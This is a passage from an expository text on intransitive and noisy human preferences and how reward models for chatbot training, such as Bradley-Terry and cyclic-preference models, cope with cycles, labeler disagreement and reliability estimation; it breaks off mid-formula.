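With an error rate of 10%, 9% of such sets of answers would be cycles. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants violated transitivity in 4.0% of cases when they had to choose, and an error rate just above 4% would be enough to explain that.

Counting cycles can also mislead when there are many options. Someone who compares 102 items consistently, except for choosing the bottom item over the top one, creates 100 three-item cycles with that one answer, because each item in between forms a cycle with those two.

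### Two conditions on choice rates

To allow for error, researchers ask about each pair many times and record P(A over B), the share of times a person chooses A over B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires the majority choices to form an order, meaning that if P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least one half, P(A over C) is too. A person with one fixed order who errs less than half the time always meets this condition.

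A person's choices may not fit a single order if the order changes from day to day. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of the same three meeting places. The adviser picks whichever is closer to where she is teaching, which is a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. By distance, the places rank ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Overall, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, although her order is consistent on any given day.

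The triangle inequality allows for such changes:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Any mixture of orders satisfies the inequality P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1. In a single order, at most two of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A" can be true, so if a person switches between orders, the probabilities of the three statements add up to at most 2. Replacing P(C over A) with 1 − P(A over C) gives the inequality. The adviser's choices are exactly at the limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If each majority in the cycle were 70%, the sum would be 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, and no mixture of orders could produce those choices.

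| Choice pattern | A over B | B over C | A over C | Majorities form an order? | Triangle sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser | 67% | 67% | 33% | No | 1.0 |
| The 70% cycle | 70% | 70% | 30% | No | 1.1 |
| Another adviser | 90% | 90% | 70% | Yes | 1.1 |
| Bradley-Terry, gaps of 1 | 73% | 73% | 88% | Yes | 0.6 |

The other adviser in Regenwetter and colleagues' story shows that majority choices can form an order even when no mixture of orders fits. Someone who is closer to A than to B 90% of the time, and closer to B than to C 90% of the time, must be closer to A than to C at least 80% of the time.

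The Bradley-Terry model makes a stronger assumption than either condition. Because reward gaps add up, it implies strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two rates. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C about 99% of the time.

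So a person's choices can satisfy the triangle inequality even when no single reward per option can describe them. The inequality tests whether the person could have some order at every moment, even if that order changes, whereas a reward model requires the order to stay the same. A majority cycle is therefore a problem for preference learning even when it comes from someone as sensible as the first adviser.

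### Gambles designed to produce cycles

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued from experimental evidence and theory that utility cannot even approximate many people's preferences in economic situations, because utility requires transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues list May's study among those that counted cycles across many respondents, who typically judged each pair only once. As the calculation above shows, such counts cannot distinguish cyclic preferences from error.

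Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, counted May's experiment among several that had found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. He set out to produce violations and did not claim to measure how common they are.

He started from a rule that an employer might use. The employer considers intelligence more important than experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable, so when two applicants differ by 3 points or less, the more experienced one gets the job. If each applicant in a row is slightly brighter and slightly less experienced than the one before, the employer will prefer the earlier applicant in every neighbouring pair. But if the last applicant scores more than 3 points above the first, the employer will prefer the last to the first. Psychologists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. It applies Luce's threshold to one attribute and uses another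 to settle the close cases.

Tversky's main experiment used five gambles that paid less as the chance of winning rose. Participants saw the payoff as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance easy to ignore. He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the 8 who seemed likely to produce cycles. They came back once a week for five weeks and judged each of the ten pairs 20 times in total, with other gambles mixed in so they would not remember their answers. The table shows the first participant's choices.

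| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $5.00 | 75% over b |
| b | 8 in 24 | $4.75 | 85% over c |
| c | 9 in 24 | $4.50 | 80% over d |
| d | 10 in 24 | $4.25 | 85% over e |
| e | 11 in 24 | $4.00 | 85% over a |

Six of the eight participants had majority cycles, and five of these were significant on Tversky's test. All the cycles ran in the direction he had predicted, which would be unlikely if they came from random choices. One participant said he took the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the better chance when they were far apart. He was asked whether this could make his preferences intransitive, and said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

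A second experiment asked students which of two college applicants they would admit, based on scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again screened participants, keeping 15 of 36, and adjusted the differences between applicants to suit each person's apparent threshold. Majority cycles appeared in 31% of the sets of three applicants, compared with 20% expected from the best-fitting choice rates that satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. Each participant judged each pair only three times, so chance alone would have produced many cycles.

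The cycles also depended on the exact gambles. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed the predicted pattern with the original five gambles. Only 6 did so when Tversky doubled the steps in the chance of winning, and 8 when he made the steps in payoff smaller.

### The reanalysis

In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky had used the wrong statistical distribution for his test. With their correction, only one participant's majority cycles were significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found that more than 600 publications had cited Tversky in the 20 years before their own paper, and fewer than 25 had cited the correction.

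They also tested Tversky's data against the triangle inequality. Five gambles give 20 versions of the inequality, and choice probabilities satisfy all 20 exactly when some mixture of orders could produce them. Six participants broke at least one version, but only one participant's violation was statistically significant, and another's was borderline. The participant in the table broke six versions. The largest sum, for gambles a, c and e, was 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. With 20 answers per pair, a sum like this has a standard error of about 0.17, so 1.15 is less than one standard error above the limit of 1.

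Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. The students judged an updated version of Tversky's gambles, a set of gambles with equal average payoffs, and a set with prizes such as films and coffee. One student significantly violated the triangle inequality in the first two sets, and nobody did in the third. Of the 54 combinations of student and gamble set, 36 satisfied every version of the inequality exactly. The researchers also examined 107 published or shared data sets that pooled many people's answers, including May's, and found 4 significant violations, about what chance would produce. However, pooled data provide little evidence about whether any one person has cyclic preferences.

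A test can fail to reject a mixture of orders even when people's choices don't come from one. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated that their test would detect a violation 77% of the time, averaged over choice rates drawn at random from those that break the inequality. Many of those rates break it by a wide margin, and a mild cycle is harder to detect. If three options form a cycle in which each is chosen over the next 70% of the time, the choice rates exceed the inequality's limit by 0.1, and each pair would need about 250 repeats for that excess to be twice its standard error.

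### How much intransitivity survives?

*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses Tversky's gambling experiment and four replications that used versions of the same gambles. Its test, which is more accurate than Iverson and Falmagne's, found significant majority cycles in three of Tversky's eight participants, while theirs found them in only one.

Ranyard and colleagues also fitted a model in which people weigh the difference in payoff against the difference in chance. The log-odds of choosing the higher payoff change by a constant amount with every step between the gambles. For the participant in the table, the fitted log-odds are

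2.52 − 0.98 × (number of steps).

This model predicts that he chooses the higher payoff 82% of the time for neighbouring gambles but 20% of the time when choosing between a and e. He usually chooses the higher payoff when gambles are one or two steps apart and the lower payoff when they are further apart, so his majority choices must form a cycle. The model fitted most people with cycles better than one with a sharp threshold like the employer's.

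Tversky and one of the replications kept only people who had seemed likely to produce cycles. The other three experiments, including Regenwetter and colleagues', tested everybody, 77 people in all. The following totals come from Ranyard and colleagues' results for those 77 people.

| Best account of the person's choices | By likelihood tests | By Bayesian comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A model with majority cycles | 24 of 77 (31%) | 31 of 77 (40%) |
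| A model that breaks the triangle inequality | 11 of 77 (14%) | 20 of 77 (26%) |

These figures depend partly on which models the researchers compared. A Bayesian comparison penalises a mixture of orders because it can take so many forms, which gives a model with two parameters an advantage. The rates also differed greatly between experiments. By the Bayesian comparison, 11 of 30 people broke the triangle inequality in one experiment and 1 of 18 did in the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues.

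Better evidence comes from four of the experiments, where Ranyard and colleagues could use separate choices by the same people to predict who would have majority cycles. Depending on the method, 19 or 20 of the 29 people they picked out had such cycles, compared with 4 or 5 of the 31 others with data. Sampling error in one set of choices would not predict cycles in another, although a stable mixture of orders could produce this result. So some people do have lasting majority cycles, but the predictions don't show that those people have cyclic preferences at any given moment.

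Response times might show whether cycles in a person's choices reflect their preferences or only noise. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, rely on the finding that people choose faster when one option is clearly better. They infer that a person prefers A to B if, for every time limit, the person chose A within the limit at least as often as B. In two data sets, with 60 and 30 people, they looked for groups of gambles in which this method identified a preference in every pair along a possible cycle. On average, 19% of these groups in one data set and 14% in the other formed a cycle. They conclude that no combination of transitive preferences and noise can explain these cycles.

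That conclusion is too strong. The proof concerns a person's true choice rates and response times, but one of the cycles presented as conclusive includes a gamble that the person chose only 12 times in 20. Somebody choosing by coin toss would pick that gamble at least that often one time in four. The method also assumes that speed reflects only strength of preference. A person who sometimes attends to payoffs and sometimes to chances, and reads payoffs faster, would violate this assumption without having a cyclic preference at any moment.

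Other gambles may produce more cycles than Tversky's. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, based theirs on a mathematical paradox. Suppose lottery A pays $2, $4 or $9 with equal chances, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7. The probability is 5/9 that A pays more than B, that B pays more than C, and that C pays more than A. Anyone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna found that such cycles could be the most common pattern with lotteries of this kind. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Michael Birnbaum has replied that changes in a person's preference order, combined with errors, could explain the choices.

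Roughly a third of people seem to have lasting majority cycles when choosing between gambles like Tversky's, and perhaps half as many make choices that no mixture of orders explains well. Both figures are probably too high for everyday choices, because Tversky picked his gambles to produce cycles and found fewer cycles when he changed the spacing.

### What one reward does with a cycle

Suppose a person judges each pair of three options 100 times, and the choices form the 70% cycle. Each option beats one rival 70 times and the other 30 times, for a total of 100 wins in 200 comparisons. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts the same total wins for each option as were observed. Equal rewards predict 50 wins against each rival, or 100 in total, so the model assigns all three options the same reward, as it would for somebody who chose by tossing a coin.

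Equal rewards do little harm in RLHF, because a reward gap of zero leaves the model's odds of writing one response rather than another unchanged. But the reward model then predicts an even split in three comparisons where the person prefers one response 70% of the time.

The result is worse if one pair is missing, for example if the person never compares A with C. The other two pairs each imply a reward gap of 0.85, so the model places A above C by 1.69 and predicts that the person would choose A 84% of the time, when they would actually choose C 70% of the time. With the penalty β at 0.5, training would multiply the odds of writing A rather than C by about 30. Missing pairs are normal in preference data, and the direction of the error depends on which pair is missing.

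### Models that can represent cycles

A model can represent a cycle by reading two responses together and predicting the choice directly, instead of giving each response its own number. Ranking many responses then requires a separate prediction for every pair. The General Preference Model avoids this by giving each response a vector, or list of numbers. It calculates a score from any two vectors, and the score changes sign when the vectors swap places. This score replaces the reward gap in the logistic function.

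In two dimensions, each vector is an arrow from the centre of a circle, and the score is proportional to the sine of the angle from one arrow to the other. Three arrows 120 degrees apart reproduce the 70% cycle exactly, because each beats the next by the same amount. But no arrow can represent a fourth response, D, that beats all three, because D beats only the arrows in one half of the circle, and three arrows 120 degrees apart never fit into one half. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that with more dimensions such a D can be represented for some cycles, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is a cycle for which it cannot.

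Their own model adds the two kinds of score together:

score(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part(A, B).

The first part is an ordinary reward gap, so D can have a high reward. The cyclic part works like the General Preference Model and should average to zero across opponents, so that it gives no response an overall advantage.

For example, Tversky's first participant chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60%, and e over a 85%, which correspond to scores of 0.85, 0.41 and 1.73. The average around the cycle, 1.00, is the cyclic part. Subtracting it leaves −0.15, −0.59 and 0.74, which fit a single order: e first, then c, then a. The cyclic part is larger than any of the reward gaps, so the order alone would wrongly predict that he usually chooses c over a and e over c.

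A cycle also means there may be no best response for a language model to learn. Several training methods instead aim for a Nash equilibrium, a way of responding that no alternative beats more than half the time. For the 70% cycle, the model would give each of the three responses a third of the time. Against A, for example, it would win 50%, 30% or 70% of comparisons depending on its response, an average of 50%. Huang and colleagues train towards an equilibrium in stages, starting with the ordered part and adding the cyclic part later.

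Their model improved on both the Bradley-Terry model and the General Preference Model on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, for example by 1.23% with the small language model Gemma-2B-it. It also learned faster than the General Preference Model on artificial data that mixed orders with cycles. Neither result measures how often people's judgements of chatbot responses are cyclic. Measuring that would require the same labeler to judge all three pairs among three responses, several times each. If each response is compared with only one other, the data cannot contain a cycle, whatever the labeler prefers.

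Another approach keeps several Bradley-Terry models and assumes that one of them, picked at random, governs each comparison. This can represent the adviser's choices but not the 70% cycle. Each Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to a mixture of orders, so a mixture of these models is too, and any mixture of orders satisfies the triangle inequality. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) fitted such a model to the choices of seven language models and found that it often predicted them better than a single order did. This result is evidence only about language models. They also fitted the model to human answers to moral dilemmas about self-driving cars and found the equivalent of about 2.6 equally common orders, but those answers came from a crowd, so the different orders may belong to different people.

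## Disagreement between people treated as noise

Developers usually show each comparison to a few people, who each answer it once. Suppose 60% of labelers choose response A and 40% choose B. This split could occur because everybody wavers and would choose A six times in ten, or because 60% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B.

If 60% of labelers choose response A over response B, every labeler may be wavering and picking A 60% of the time, or 60% may firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. In both cases, two labelers picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and the Bradley-Terry model fits the same reward gap, 0.41. The difference shows only when the same person answers again, because a person who wavers repeats their answer 52% of the time, while a person with a firm preference always does. If everybody wavers, either response suits people about equally well,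 but if there are two firm groups, a chatbot that always gives A disappoints 40% of its users.

When people disagree about which response is better, it is hard to check a labeler's work. Companies often have an expert judge a sample of the same pairs. But if the expert and a careful labeler each have a 60% chance of preferring the same response, they will agree only 52% of the time, and a labeler who tosses a coin will agree with the expert 50% of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, estimate that on three of four real datasets even an ideal check would need 100 to 500 answers per labeler. They propose showing each labeler some pairs twice instead. A labeler with firm tastes might repeat 95% of their answers, even if nobody shares those tastes, and a few dozen repeated pairs would easily distinguish this from coin-tossing. But a careful labeler whose preferences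 waver would still look careless.

### How often do labelers agree?

Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two labelers give the same answer. Some of it is luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two labelers agree on 65% of pairs and each picks the left-hand response half the time, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.30. When answers also show the strength of a preference, a weighted κ can penalise each disagreement by the square of its size, so that opposite strong preferences are penalised much more than "slightly better" against "much better".

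*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the individual answers behind two datasets that had previously come with only one combined answer per pair of responses. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. Agreement between labelers, measured by weighted κ, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2. The paper counts a pair as contested if labelers preferred different responses and at least one of them felt strongly, which was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

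The share of contested pairs depends on how many people label each pair. If nine in ten people prefer A, four labelers will split on 34% of such pairs, and 25 labelers will split on 93%. If the public is divided 60/40 on a pair, four labelers will still all agree 16% of the time.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted κ of 0.89 for a newer dataset of over 40,000 pairs from more than 6,400 labelers. This seems to show far more agreement, but they calculated κ after keeping only the three answers per pair that agreed most, out of three to five, and dropping pairs where even those differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero.

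This filter would produce high agreement from almost any data. If three people each rolled a die to choose among the six answers for every pair, the two-point rule would drop 72% of the pairs, and κ on the rest would be about 0.8. Wang and colleagues also credit strict recruitment and quality control, which may well have helped, but little can be inferred from 0.89 about how often their labelers disagreed before filtering.

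Disagreement over open-ended requests is easier to see when many people judge the same responses. For *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 people judged each of 500 pairs of responses to such requests. They often disagreed widely, and on some pairs their judgements were spread almost evenly across all the available options. Reward models tracked the average human judgement less closely on pairs that people disagreed on. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because the average preference on such a pair is close to zero, which leaves little for a model to predict.

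### Why labelers disagree

Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten sources of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 pairs from each dataset, and a pair could have more than one source.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
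| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
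| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

For instance, when someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response ran to 356 words and the other to 53. Labelers can reasonably disagree about which is better. Even the disagreements in the last row, which covers errors in the responses, are not all labelers' mistakes, because one labeler may miss an error that another may notice but consider minor.

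Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than error. Their evidence makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, because they inferred the reasons for disagreement from the texts. If two labelers were guessing, and one chose a long response while the other chose a short one, the researchers would probably classify the pair under "length". The three researchers agreed only moderately on the sources of disagreement, with κ just under 0.6, and nobody judged the same pair twice.

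According to *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026), MultiPref's labelers said they were absolutely or fairly confident in 96% of their answers. But confidence is weak evidence of a firm preference, since most of Wu's participants did not object when asked to defend a response they had rejected.

Whatever causes people to disagree, a reward model should give contested pairs smaller reward gaps than pairs on which people agree. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Bradley-Terry models either on the majority answer to each pair or on every individual answer. They measured how often a random contested pair received a smaller gap than a random agreed pair, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rate was 44% to 46% on MultiPref and 48% to 49% on HelpSteer2. With only 500 test pairs per dataset, the shortfall could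 be luck, but the models clearly did not tend to give contested pairs smaller gaps.

This is surprising for the models trained on every answer, because a 60/40 split should teach them a reward gap of only 0.41. On MultiPref, that training lowered the average probability the model gave its choices on agreed pairs from 79% to 67%, but it did not help the model distinguish contested pairs from them. A network is trained on only a few answers per pair and has to predict from the text alone how divisive a new pair will be.

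Zhang and colleagues did better with a model that predicts both an average reward for each response and how much people's rewards vary around it. It scored 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and was as accurate as the Bradley-Terry models at predicting which response people chose. So disagreement can be predicted from the text, though not very well.

### Pooling people who rank responses differently

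Suppose everyone has complete, transitive preferences and answers without error. Of 100 people, 60 rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Each person judges every pair once.

| Comparison | Actual share | Share predicted by the pooled Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Most people prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C. But B has the most wins in total, with 140 (40 against A and 100 against C) to A's 120 and C's 40. The fitted model puts B first, 0.31 above A, and puts A 1.24 above C. It therefore wrongly predicts that most people prefer B to A.

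The same thing happens whenever each pair is compared equally often. As with the 70% cycle, the best-fitting model reproduces each response's total wins, and predicted wins rise with reward, so the order of the rewards must match the order of total wins. Ranking candidates by total wins is a voting rule called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the general result for any "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who answered or which instructions they followed.

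B may be the right winner, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 people rank A last. As with cycles, leaving out a pair can change the result. If nobody compares B with C, the model scores A 0.41 above B and gives B and C the same score, although all 100 people prefer B to C.

People can also gain by lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60 people who like A best claim to rank B last, B's total falls from 140 to 80. A still has 120 and now comes first.

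Pooling can also fail a minority with a lot at stake. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of these students have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The poorer students need this information badly, but they are outnumbered, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank the options correctly by average benefit from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

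Under mild conditions, the pooled rewards rank responses by average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. This fails when some responses divide people more than others, as information about Pell Grants does.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the comparison with voting is imperfect, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can write an unlimited number of responses and changes as developers collect more data. Pooling people's preferences is still common. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the eight *Skywork-Reward-V2* reward models on 26 million preference pairs using only the Bradley-Terry objective, and the best of them beat every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks.

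### Estimating who is reliable

Instead of counting all answers equally, a developer can try to work out whose answers to trust. The idea goes back to a 1979 method by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene for estimating observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Huang and colleagues adapted it to chatbot comparisons in 2026:

1. Reduce each answer to "A", "tie" or "B".
2. Start with a guess at the true preference for each pair, such as the majority answer.
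3. For each labeler, estimate how often he or she gives each answer when the true preference is A, a tie or B.
4. Use these rates to recalculate how probable each true preference is for each pair.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle. A labeler's reliability is then his or her rate of correct answers, averaged over the three possible true preferences.
6. Give each pair its most probable preference, and discard the pair if that is a tie.
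7. Train on the remaining pairs, with more weight on those where reliable labelers agree.

Suppose there are no ties, A and B are equally likely beforehand, and one labeler who is right 80% of the time picks A. Two others, each right 60% of the time, pick B. The odds in favor of A are (0.8/0.2) × (0.4/0.6)², or about 1.8 to 1, so the method infers A with a probability of 64%, even though two of the three labelers picked B.

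The weights in step 7 are less drastic. By default, the formula gives a unanimous pair a weight of 0.88 and a pair on which equally reliable labelers split three to two a weight of 0.51. Step 6 has a larger effect on the data. Simply averaging the labelers' answers produced ties in 12% of pairs in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, while the new method found ties in 29% and 32%, respectively.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. An AI judge compared the responses of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GPT-4's, correcting for length. The Llama model won 35.6% of these comparisons when trained on MultiPref with ordinary DPO and 38.3% with the new method. Its win rate fell to 35.8% when the new method was used without the reliability estimates, but only to 37.5% without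 the weights.

The gain may come more from dropping contested pairs than from knowing which labelers are reliable. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its labelers, so Huang and colleagues treated answers in the same position in each pair's list as if they came from the same person. The method usually helped there too. They also tried discarding answers that labelers had marked as unsure, which raised the win rate only to 36.1%. But that removed just 4% of answers, while their method discarded an extra 17% of pairs. A fairer comparison would drop the same number of pairs as their method, choosing those with the closest votes.

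Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate reliability during training, using the language model's own predictions. Let p be the probability the model gives to a labeler's answer, and η the labeler's estimated reliability. The probability that the answer is correct is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

The labeler's new reliability is the average of w over all the labeler's answers. If η is 90% and the model gives the recorded answer only a 5% chance, w is 32%. With the DPO loss, the push towards that answer is proportional to w − p, which is 0.27 here, compared with 0.95 in ordinary training. Training therefore still moves towards the surprising answer, but much less strongly. Cao and colleagues write that training moves away from such an answer, but with this loss their formula implies that only for labelers with reliability below one half.

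### When a minority looks unreliable

Both methods assume that each pair has one true preference, so they can mistake differences in taste for error. Suppose ten labelers judge many pairs and never contradict themselves. Half the pairs differ in accuracy, and everyone picks the accurate response. The other half differ in length, and six labelers always pick the shorter response while four pick the longer one.

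With ties left out, Huang and colleagues' method would take the majority's answers as true and rate the six as 100% reliable. The other four would agree with the majority only half the time, so the method would rate them as 50% reliable, the same as someone tossing a coin. Their answers would then have no effect on which response the method infers to be better, even on accuracy, where they are always right. The pairs about length would also seem less contested than they are, because weighting people by reliability turns a 60/40 split into 75/25.

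The method of Cao and colleagues can compound the problem. As the model learns the majority's taste, it assigns lower probability to the minority's answers, lowers its estimate of the minority's reliability, and so learns less from them. On MultiPref, the method rated a large group of labelers as reliable and discounted the answers of a smaller group. Nobody has checked whether the smaller group was careless or had different tastes. When Cao and colleagues corrupted a known share of labels, their estimates tracked reliability closely, but that test used artificial noise, not a consistent difference in taste.

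*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between labelers, separates systematic variation from random variation. A model can learn only the systematic variation, but a single reliability score per labeler mixes the two.

Huang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, writing that the true preference in their method is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer" and only summarises conflicting answers. This changes how to interpret the result, but the calculation still counts every departure from the inferred preference as an error.

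They have a better reply on matters of taste. Labelers often disagree about creative writing and personal advice, and these pairs tend to get low weights, so the model learns little from either side. That is reasonable when no group should prevail. But it leaves the chatbot with whatever style it had before, and the example above shows that a steady minority can still lose its influence. The tests would reveal little of this, because they use AI judges. Zhang and colleagues found that one such judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that people disagreed on and 73% of those they agreed on.

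Asking each labeler the same question twice can avoid this problem. In the example, all ten labelers would give the same answer both times, so a reliability score based on self-agreement would rate the minority as highly as the majority. The repeated questions must be identical, because different scores on merely similar prompts need not be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the median PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. Self-agreement also cannot detect a labeler who always picks the longer response without reading either.

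Another option is to keep the disagreement in the reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a range of rewards for each response. Their labelers followed one of two instructions, to prefer helpful responses or to prefer harmless ones, and the training data did not include which instruction applied. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. A response that is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other has a wide predicted range, so judging each response by the bottom 1% of its range penalizes such responses. This method cut the rate to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

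## Why one person's choices vary: three statistical accounts

Suppose a labeler judges the same two responses ten times, picking A seven times and B three times. The three choices of B may be slips, misjudgments of how good the responses are, or real preferences for B at those moments. The ten choices imply different rewards depending on which explanation is right.

### Slips, perception errors and random preference

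In the slip account, a person has a fixed preference and reports the wrong option with a fixed probability e. Someone who prefers A therefore chooses it with probability

P(A over B) = 1 − e,

however much better A is. Economists call these slips "trembles".

In the perception-error account, each option has a fixed value u, but the person perceives it with an error that differs from one occasion to the next:

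P(A over B) = P(u(A) + error for A > u(B) + error for B).

Thurstone's 1927 model assumes normally distributed errors. With two options, Luce's 1959 choice rule gives the Bradley-Terry formula, which corresponds to assuming that the difference between the options' errors follows a logistic distribution. With suitable scaling, the two models' choice probabilities never differ by more than about one percentage point.

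Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed the random-preference account in 1963. Here a person has several utility functions, one for each state of mind, and chance determines which one applies at the moment of choice:

P(A over B) = the total probability of the states of mind in which u(A) > u(B).

The adviser who prefers whichever meeting place is closest to that day's classroom is an example.

*Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 2010) uses a pair of gambles to show how perception error differs from random preference. One gamble offers an even chance of €20 or nothing, and the other an even chance of €20 or 5 cents. The second is at least as good whatever happens, so a person would prefer it in any state of mind. But it is only slightly more valuable, so a small error in perceiving either gamble could make the first look better. The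 table compares this pair with an easy choice and a real trade-off.

| Account | €5 chosen over €20 | €20 or nothing chosen over €20 or 5 cents | Less usual choice between a sure €9 and an even chance of €20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | With probability e | With probability e | With probability e |
| Perception error | Almost never | Nearly half the time | More often the closer the two values are |
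| Random preference | Never | Never | As often as the less common states of mind occur |

### Which account fits people's choices?

Slips alone cannot explain the kidney studies, in which people almost always repeated their answers to easy pairs but often changed them on controversial ones. Nor can they explain a 1998 experiment with gambles that Loomes and colleagues describe. Its 92 participants each made 45 choices twice. In the 40 pairs that involved a trade-off, people changed their answer 18.4% of the time. In the other five pairs, one gamble was better in every respect, and people chose the worse one in only 13 of 920 choices, or 1.4%.

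If slips caused all the changes, the slip rate e would be about 10%, since 2e(1 − e) would have to equal 18.4%. People would then have chosen the worse gamble about 94 times instead of 13. A slip rate of 1.4% would produce changes in only 2.8% of pairs, so most of the changes must have another cause.

The 13 mistakes also count against the simplest version of perception error. The better gamble typically had only a 5-point higher chance of the top prize, so misperception should have caused many more mistakes. Random preference with an occasional slip fits these figures well. But mistakes are not always this rare. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants failed to say they preferred an obviously better gamble 11% of the time, although some of those answers may have been ties or "I don't know".

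People may discard an option that is worse in every respect before they weigh up any values, so perception error could still explain their other choices. Loomes and colleagues therefore also tested pairs that required a trade-off. Their 274 participants chose six times between an 80% chance of €22, with nothing otherwise, and an 80% chance of €20, with €8 otherwise. Both gambles pay €17.60 on average. Participants also stated, six times for each gamble, the sure sum they considered equally good. When each person's answers for the two gambles were compared, the sum for the €22 gamble was higher in 41% of comparisons. If the same errors affected choices, people should have chosen the €22 gamble about 41% of the time. They chose it 3.3% of the time, and 243 people never chose it.

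Random preference can explain the difference. People may be more cautious on some occasions than others, which makes the sums they name vary. But anyone who is at all cautious prefers the gamble that pays at least €8, so their choice hardly varies.

When people named the sum of money that would be as good as a gamble, their answers varied more for a 25% chance of €84 than for an 80% chance of €22, with average standard deviations of €4.43 and €2.51. When they instead named the chance of winning €120 that would be as good as each gamble, the order reversed, with standard deviations of 3.3 and 7.3 percentage points. If each gamble came with its own perception error, answers should have varied more for the same gamble in both tasks. Random preference predicts the reversal, because a change in a person's caution affects their answer most when the two things they are matching differ greatly in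 risk.

However, the experiment also counts against a version of random preference in which every state of mind has a consistent order. For most pairs of gambles, over 60% of people gave typical answers to the three tasks that did not fit any single order. This result also weakens the comparison between choices and named sums, because people can weigh gambles differently when they price them, as the casino experiments showed. The prices may therefore be a poor guide to the errors people make when choosing.

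Perception error also does better if some pairs are harder to compare than others. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, study models of the form

P(A over B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / s(A, B)),

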